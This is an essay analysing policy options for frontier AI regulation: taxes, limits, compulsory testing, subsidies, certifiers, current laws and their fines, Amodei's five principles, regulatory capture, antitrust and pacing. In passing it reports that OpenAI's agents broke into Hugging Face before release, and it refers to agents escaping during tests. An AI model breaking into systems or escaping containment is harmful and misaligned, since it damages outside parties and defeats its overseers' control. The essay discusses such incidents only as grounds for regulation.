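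A tax could also pay for inspectors, and setting it for that purpose doesn't require an estimate of the harm. For 2026, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, at most $10 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, a 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue would raise $68 million a year. Tax bills can also pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes, though the president can still veto them.

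### When a limit is better than a tax

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) considers a regulator who doesn't know exactly how much a company gains from a harmful activity. The regulator can tax the activity and let the company choose the amount, or limit the amount directly. Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on how fast the harm from each additional unit rises, compared with how fast the company's gain from it falls.

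Suppose a developer's gain from one more unit of computing power starts at $120 million and falls by $10 million with each unit it uses, while the harm to others from one more unit starts at zero and rises by $30 million. The two are equal at 3 units, where both are $90 million. The regulator can therefore expect the same result from a limit of 3 units or a tax of $90 million a unit.

If the regulator was wrong and the developer's gain starts at $160 million, the best amount is 4 units. The limit holds the developer to 3 units, which costs society $20 million, while the tax lets it expand to 7, which costs $180 million. The tax does nine times as much damage because harm rises three times as fast as the gain falls. If harm rose only a third as fast as the gain fell, the tax would do a ninth as much damage as the limit.

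This supports taxing harms that build up gradually, such as those from carbon emissions, and setting limits where a small step could take society from safety into serious danger. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold is an extreme case, because there is no risk below it and may be a great deal just above it. A tax set slightly too low could let every developer cross the threshold.

A regulator who misjudges how harmful AI will be will normally set a tax and a limit equally badly, so Weitzman's result doesn't support the argument that limits are better because nobody knows the harm. The choice between them depends on how steeply the harm rises, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

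A limit also has to be set on something measurable. Ball points out that many legal thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. He would regulate the companies that build frontier AI instead of individual models.

### Testing first, then deciding

A regulator can also let a few people try an AI system before deciding whether everyone may have it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares this approach with taxes and damages. In its model, developers tend to be more optimistic than society about harm to outsiders, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each developer is.

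An invented example shows how the policies differ. An AI system is worth $100 a year to each user, and the developer charges that much for it. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that each user's activity does $1,000 of harm a year to other people, while the developer thinks the chance is 2%. If the first year shows that the system is harmful, it comes off the market for the second. The more people use the system in the first year, the more likely it is that its harmfulness will be known by the end of that year. The chance is 40% if 16% of the population uses it, 49% if 24% does, and 100% if everyone does. If the first year doesn't settle whether the system is harmful, it stays off the market in the second under every policy except damages. Under damages, everyone uses the system in the first year, so the question is always settled.

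| Policy | Share of people using it in the first year | Society's gain per person over two years if the regulator is right | The same if the developer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for all harm | 100% | −$20 | $178 |
| Tax on expected harm | 24% | $15 | $67 |
| Compulsory test, then approval | 16% | $16 | $52 |
| Ban | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The developer expects to pay only $20 in damages for each user, so the threat of lawsuits doesn't deter it from releasing the system to everyone at once. A tax based on the regulator's estimate would be $200 a user, enough to prevent a general release. But the developer is so confident the system will pass its test that it still tests on too many people. With a compulsory test, the regulator sets the size of the test group and doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy reaches the social optimum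 in their model, whereas damages and ordinary taxes generally don't.

The test beats the tax by only $1 a person in this example. It matters far more whether the regulator is right about the risk, because if the developer is right, damages are by far the best policy. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, so their proof can't show that regulators know better than developers.

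The result also depends on what the developer can choose. In an earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), developers also decided how innovative to make the system. Testing and approval fell short of the optimum in that version because a developer could still choose the wrong level of innovation. The newer version takes the design as given.

When a developer's liability is limited, damages work even less well, while testing and approval remain effective. This is the strongest reason to prefer testing and approval for frontier AI, but the model leaves out two dangers. In the model, harm during a test grows with the number of users, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had used them. The regulator in the model can also withdraw a system that turns out badly, which is impossible once a developer has published its weights. If a release can't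 be reversed, the regulator should simply allow the system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise.

### Paying for safety

A subsidy requires less information than a tax, because the government would have to know the developer's share of the harm but not the probability of disaster. The developer in the opening example bears 4% of the harm, so it would choose the best level of safety effort if the government paid 96% of the cost of that effort. Taxpayers would spend $751 million, and outsiders' expected loss would fall by $4.6 billion. The government would also have to decide what counts as safety effort, because a developer that paid only 4% of the cost would relabel as much of its ordinary work as it could.

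Subsidies can make AI less safe when developers are racing. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. But a subsidy to a company only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely.

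The same paper finds that, among equal competitors, a higher price for computing power makes AI safer only if performance grows faster than safety as resources increase. If safety grows faster, a tax on chips makes the race more dangerous.

### Certificates in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball wants to replace some lawsuits with private inspection. A government commission would license several private certifiers, which would set standards and audit their members every year. Joining one would be voluntary and would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. A developer would lose this protection if it broke the certifier's rules or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would still be liable if its own agents escaped during a test.

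Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone. A general-purpose technology has so many possible misuses that making its supplier pay for all of them could destroy the industry. He also worries that a single unpredictable verdict could set American developers back by months.

Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of its members would lose their protection at once. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier that accepts careless companies.

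The scheme's main weakness is that protection from lawsuits is worth little to a developer that doesn't expect to pay much anyway. In the opening example, a developer without protection expects costs of $339 million, including its own losses from a disaster. Even if certification removed all of those losses, the developer would refuse to join if the standard cost more than $339 million. Spending that much would cut the risk of disaster from 1% to 0.37%, still about nine times the best level for society. A certifier that demanded the full $782 million would have no members. To reduce the risk further, the government would have to make certification compulsory or increase the liability of developers that stay out.

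### Current laws and their fines

Most of the current laws make developers reveal information.

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Failure it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Hidden information | Developers set their own safety standards |
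| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Hidden information | Little control over how fast or how safely developers build |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Hidden information | The audits don't start until 2028 |
| The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect weights | Hidden information, harm to outsiders | No common limit on speed |
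| The US pre-release access framework, from June 2026 | Voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release | Hidden information, harm to outsiders | Rules that the government won't publish |

None of these laws stops a commercial race, pays developers for safety research on the scale discussed above, or governs how armed forces use AI. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

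California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. Such a fine may still persuade a company to publish a document that costs little to write, but not to reveal damaging news. A company selling $79 billion of shares, as Anthropic did in November, would lose $790 million if a reported incident lowered the price by 1%. In that case, the penalties for misleading investors deter more strongly than the fines for late reporting.

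The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. In the opening example, a developer saves a net $451 million by choosing the level of safety effort that is best for itself rather than for society. A $2 billion fine would remove that incentive if the developer believed there was at least a 23% chance of having to pay it.

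No fine in these laws is large enough to enforce a speed limit. Under Gan's formula, a lab that secretly finished two months ahead of two equal rivals would raise its expected payoff by more than 5%, which is over $110 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. A regulator would need the power to block a model. The EU has this power, because it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

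The American government has used such a power without a dedicated law. The June executive order behind the access framework says it creates no licensing requirement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the order to require testing. Two days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 19 days. Losing even a tenth of its revenue for 19 days, at the third-quarter rate, would cost Anthropic about $350 million, far more than a state fine. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the government's approach a licensing system in practice. Developers haven't seen the standard, so they can't plan their safety work around it.

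### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. They address more of the failures than any current American law.

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. This addresses hidden information at an earlier stage than a rule about releases.
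- **Compulsory testing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. This resembles the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues favour, and it works even if the developer could never pay for a disaster.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety work, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.
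- **A limit on self-improvement.** Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors. This is a common rule against racing. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.
- **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability if their safeguards had not kept up, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. This is the kind of limit that Weitzman's argument supports if harm rises steeply.

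The waiting period would be the easiest limit to write into law, because it needs only a date and a list of models. But a developer could keep using its previous model for research during the wait, and inspectors would have to check how the company was using the new one internally. The pacing rule is more ambitious, because it requires a measure of adequate safeguards, which nobody yet has.

Mowshowitz supports risk assessments and testing but doubts they will constrain companies much. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law but keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. A company that wanted to evade the rules could do the same with its risk assessments. He also says developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

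Amodei opposes the kind of bargain that Ball offers. He wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed every regulation, and he would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Shavell's reasoning and the warning by van der Merwe and colleagues about immunity both support his position. The five principles don't cover military AI or fund safety research.

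Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a ban is the right policy when a release can't be reversed and its expected harm exceeds its benefits. Amodei rejects a ban because he believes developers can build superintelligent AI safely and fears that authoritarian states would build it first.

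## Could regulation do worse than the market it corrects?

The last of the five premises in the case for regulation is that governments can close part of the gap at a cost smaller than the harm they prevent. The other four premises don't establish this. If developers spend too little on safety, an ideal rule would make society better off, but a legislature may not pass that rule, and an agency may not enforce it well.

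The economist Harold Demsetz made this point in 1969 in a reply to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that private companies invest too little in invention, so government should pay for more of it. Demsetz answered that studying only the market can't show whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and gives the prize to the second. Demsetz called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach" because it measures a real market against an ideal. He wanted economists to compare real institutions. Government officials, for example, dislike risk as companies do, and politicians especially dislike the risk of losing office.

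Demsetz's argument changes the standard a rule has to meet, but he didn't conclude that markets always win. In the opening example, total expected costs are $5.1 billion without regulation and $1.0 billion at the social optimum. To do better than the market, a real rule only has to bring costs below $5.1 billion. Suppose a law makes the developer spend the ideal $782 million, but half the money goes on useless paperwork. Expected costs are then $2.2 billion, less than half of what they are without regulation. The law does worse than the market only if less than about a fifth of the money is useful.

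Misjudging the risk can do more damage than paperwork does. If the risk without safety effort were 0.02% instead of 2%, the law would make the developer spend $782 million to prevent $98 million of expected harm. On these figures, the law is worth having only if that risk is above about 0.16%.

### How an industry acquires its regulator

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), gave a reason to expect that real rules will often serve the companies they regulate. A government can keep competitors out of an industry by force, which no company can do for itself. Stigler's first example was the limit on American oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one.

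Voters put up with this because $5 billion was only about $25 per American, too little to justify studying oil policy. An oil company had enough at stake to hire lobbyists and give politicians money. The same problem that stops the public from buying its own safety also stops it from watching the regulator.

Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938, and that the federal insurer of bank deposits had cut the entry of new banks by 60%. According to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, economists now call this regulatory capture, though Stigler's article never used the phrase.

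Stigler's critics accept that capture happens but not that it explains most regulation. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Sam Peltzman writes that industries often resist new regulation and then shape it once it exists. Daniel Carpenter adds that large drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, although they stood to benefit. He also shows how a rule that was neutral when written can end up favouring big companies. A regulator has more data on an old company than on a new one, so it can reasonably trust the old one sooner.

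Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets an agency to weaken a rule rather than use it against rivals. A captured AI regulator could shut out start-ups or approve whatever the leading developers submit.

### Is pacing a cartel?

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law so that rival companies could hold certain safety discussions. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". By October, AI companies had approached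 Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the economic case against Amodei's proposal. Developers spend heavily on training because they fear being overtaken. If they all slowed down together, each could cut that spending without falling behind. Compliance costs would weigh most on new companies. A safety programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

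Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object to companies slowing down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. In most of the race models, a slowdown works well only if companies do it together.

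American antitrust law makes this a serious problem. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they condemn a plain agreement to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause could look like one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also prove that an agreement existed. Safety may be no defence even if a court weighs the benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

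Companies can still cooperate in many ways under antitrust law. In 2014, federal agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for reports of incidents and flaws in AI models, but not for agreements on release dates or the speed of development. OpenAI said it needed no waiver to discuss safety with its rivals.

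Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance from the agencies. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched this service in July 2026. In August it withdrew a letter from 1987, so a company can't be sure the department's answer will last. Private plaintiffs could still sue whatever the department said.

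The best reply to the cartel charge is for the government to set the limit itself. Felstead notes that companies obeying a law are not conspiring, so a statute would largely remove the antitrust problem. One of the Chamber's experts opposed an antitrust exemption and favoured regulation in advance, because developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep the public safe.

A common limit could be a good or bad idea even if the leading companies would profit from it. Gan's labs gain from one because they are more likely to survive, while a cartel gains because it can spend less or charge more. It is more useful to look at whom the limit binds. A speed limit on only the most advanced models lets smaller companies catch up, which a cartel would want to prevent. An expensive licence for every developer, however, would protect the leaders.

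The objection is strongest for open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't monitor how people use such a model or stop them from removing its safeguards, so a rule that requires either would amount to a ban. Open models also have benefits. Hugging Face, for example, relied on one to investigate the July break-in. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but he warned that this could change. A regulator could test open models before release and block only those with specific dangerous abilities, but for those models it may have no milder remedy than a ban.

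### Would development move abroad?

Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". Stigler saw a similar difficulty in regulating only part of a market. If business executives in one state organised to raise their pay, employers would recruit elsewhere.

Regulation that pushes AI development abroad raises total risk only if foreign developers work more dangerously than domestic developers did before the rule. Suppose a domestic rule halves the danger of each unit of AI development at home but drives a share m of that work abroad. If total risk is the sum of the danger from each unit, it rises only if foreign work is more than (1 + m)/(2m) times as dangerous as domestic work was before the rule. If a tenth of the work moves, that threshold is 5.5 times. If half moves, it is 1.5 times.

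Any estimate of how much AI development would move abroad is a guess, and the amount depends on how lawmakers write the rule. A company can avoid a rule about where it trains models by training them elsewhere, but it would have to give up American customers to avoid a rule about what it sells in the United States. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell models in Europe. But a sales rule wouldn't cover a foreign laboratory's most dangerous model if the laboratory kept it for its own use or for its government.

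The calculation also leaves out how foreign developers respond. They might speed up if they saw a chance to take the lead, or slow down if they depend on copying American models, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing. The relocation objection is therefore weak against tests and security rules that delay a leading developer only briefly, but much stronger against a long pause in one country when a careless rival is only months behind.

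Under Amodei's plan, democratic countries would coordinate first. The state-run newspaper China Daily called this a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plan also aims to widen America's lead, which gives China little reason to join.

### Rules that go out of date

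Ball estimates that an AI capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within 12 months. If so, a regulator can't set a fixed threshold that both exempts small companies and keeps covering dangerous models. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model with some dangerous ability. If the rule covers every model with that ability, then after two years it will apply to developers with only $10 million to spend. If it covers only models that cost at least $1 billion, then after a year it will miss most of the dangerous ones.

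A rule can also remain in place after it has served its purpose because people come to depend on it. In the collection on Stigler, the economist Andrei Shleifer gives the example of American firefighters. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires fell by 43% while the number of firefighters rose by 54%. Fire engines now respond to medical emergencies alongside ambulances, which he says saves few if any lives, and the firefighters' unions defend the practice. AI evaluators could likewise keep selling a test long after it stops detecting anything useful.

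Shleifer also blames bad incentives inside agencies. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paused a Covid-19 vaccine after about seven cases of blood clots in seven million doses. He forecast tens of thousands of extra infections, and argued that the public blames the agency for deaths from a vaccine but not for infections that the vaccine would have prevented. He only forecast those extra infections, and the FDA restricted the vaccine in 2022 because of the clots. But an AI regulator would have a similar reason to delay a useful medical model, since few people would know that it could have saved them.

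Developers know their own models better than regulators do, which is a good argument for requiring them to produce evidence and against specifying in law exactly which safeguards they must use.

### A success in medicines and a failure in aviation

Drug approval is the most obvious model for compulsory AI testing, and it has at least one clear success. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence, and she had still not approved the application when doctors found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but the United States had only 17 known cases, though the company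 had given samples to doctors there.

Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring proof that new drugs work. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it, with little sign that the law had improved the drugs that did reach the market. The law probably caused only part of the decline. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet have such a requirement. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the stricter American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

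*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) notes that large companies can bear such costs more easily than small ones. Patients and doctors also gained better evidence about which drugs work, though the value of that evidence is hard to price. The 1938 law is therefore easier to defend than the 1962 one.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the market for forty years, is a clearer failure. Congress ended its control over routes and fares in 1978 and later closed it, but left the separate federal safety rules for aircraft in force. *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (Morrison and Winston, 1986) estimated that travellers gained about $6 billion a year from the change, in 1977 dollars. Flying continued to get safer, so safety had not depended on keeping new airlines out.

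The two cases suggest that regulators do the most good when they demand evidence about a specific danger, and the most harm when they decide who may compete. Kelsey knew what kind of evidence to ask for, but nobody yet knows what kind to ask for about some of the worst risks from AI.

### A government that also wants to win

A government that sees AI as a race has its own reasons to tolerate risk. In September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that he attacked the companies' efforts to slow down. His Defense Department has told officials that moving too slowly is the bigger danger. The American Conservative adds that agencies dependent on a few AI suppliers will want to protect them from setbacks. Such a government might write weak rules, exempt its own suppliers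 or use its safety powers to punish a company it dislikes.

One reply is that some parts of government are not in the AI race. California and New York do not have to equip an army, and both passed safety laws while the federal government was promoting faster AI development. Courts and a new Congress can also check a president, though Congress may want to beat China as much as the president does.

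Even a government that wants to win the AI race has reasons to regulate some dangers. It doesn't want criminals to get help with biological weapons, or foreign spies to steal its companies' models. It has much less reason to limit the speed of development, because that could let a rival get ahead. American policy has followed this pattern so far. Better-written rules can't solve this problem, and a lasting limit on speed probably requires rival states to accept one too.

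### What a durable rule would need

Lawmakers can do more about the other three objections. To avoid the dilemma over thresholds, they could apply the expensive duties, such as embedded evaluators and yearly audits, only to companies whose total spending on AI development is high. Ball also favours regulating companies rather than models, because developers now update their models almost every week. A small company whose model might have a dangerous ability would still need to have it tested, but the government could pay for the test.

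Evaluators also need money that doesn't come from the companies they judge. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that will be tempted to apply for one, and an evaluator whom Anthropic pays well has a reason to please it. He compares company-paid evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Anthropic is spending about 20 times as much each year on one evaluator as the federal office that tests AI models receives. A levy on all large developers could pay for evaluators whom a public agency chooses and rotates.

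Expiry dates would help with outdated rules. In 1971 Peltzman worked on a White House plan to let trucking companies and railways compete more freely. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, blocked it because most congressional districts had truckers and members of their union. Ford made the same plan a priority as president a few years later, when prices were rising and a bankrupt railway was costing taxpayers billions. Congress passed all of it within five years. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule before it becomes that expensive.

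But an expiry date also gives an industry a regular chance to kill a good rule by blocking its renewal. Expiry dates therefore suit the details that go out of date fastest, such as spending thresholds, lists of required tests and the length of waiting periods. The power to demand evidence and block a dangerous model should stay in force until Congress votes to remove it.
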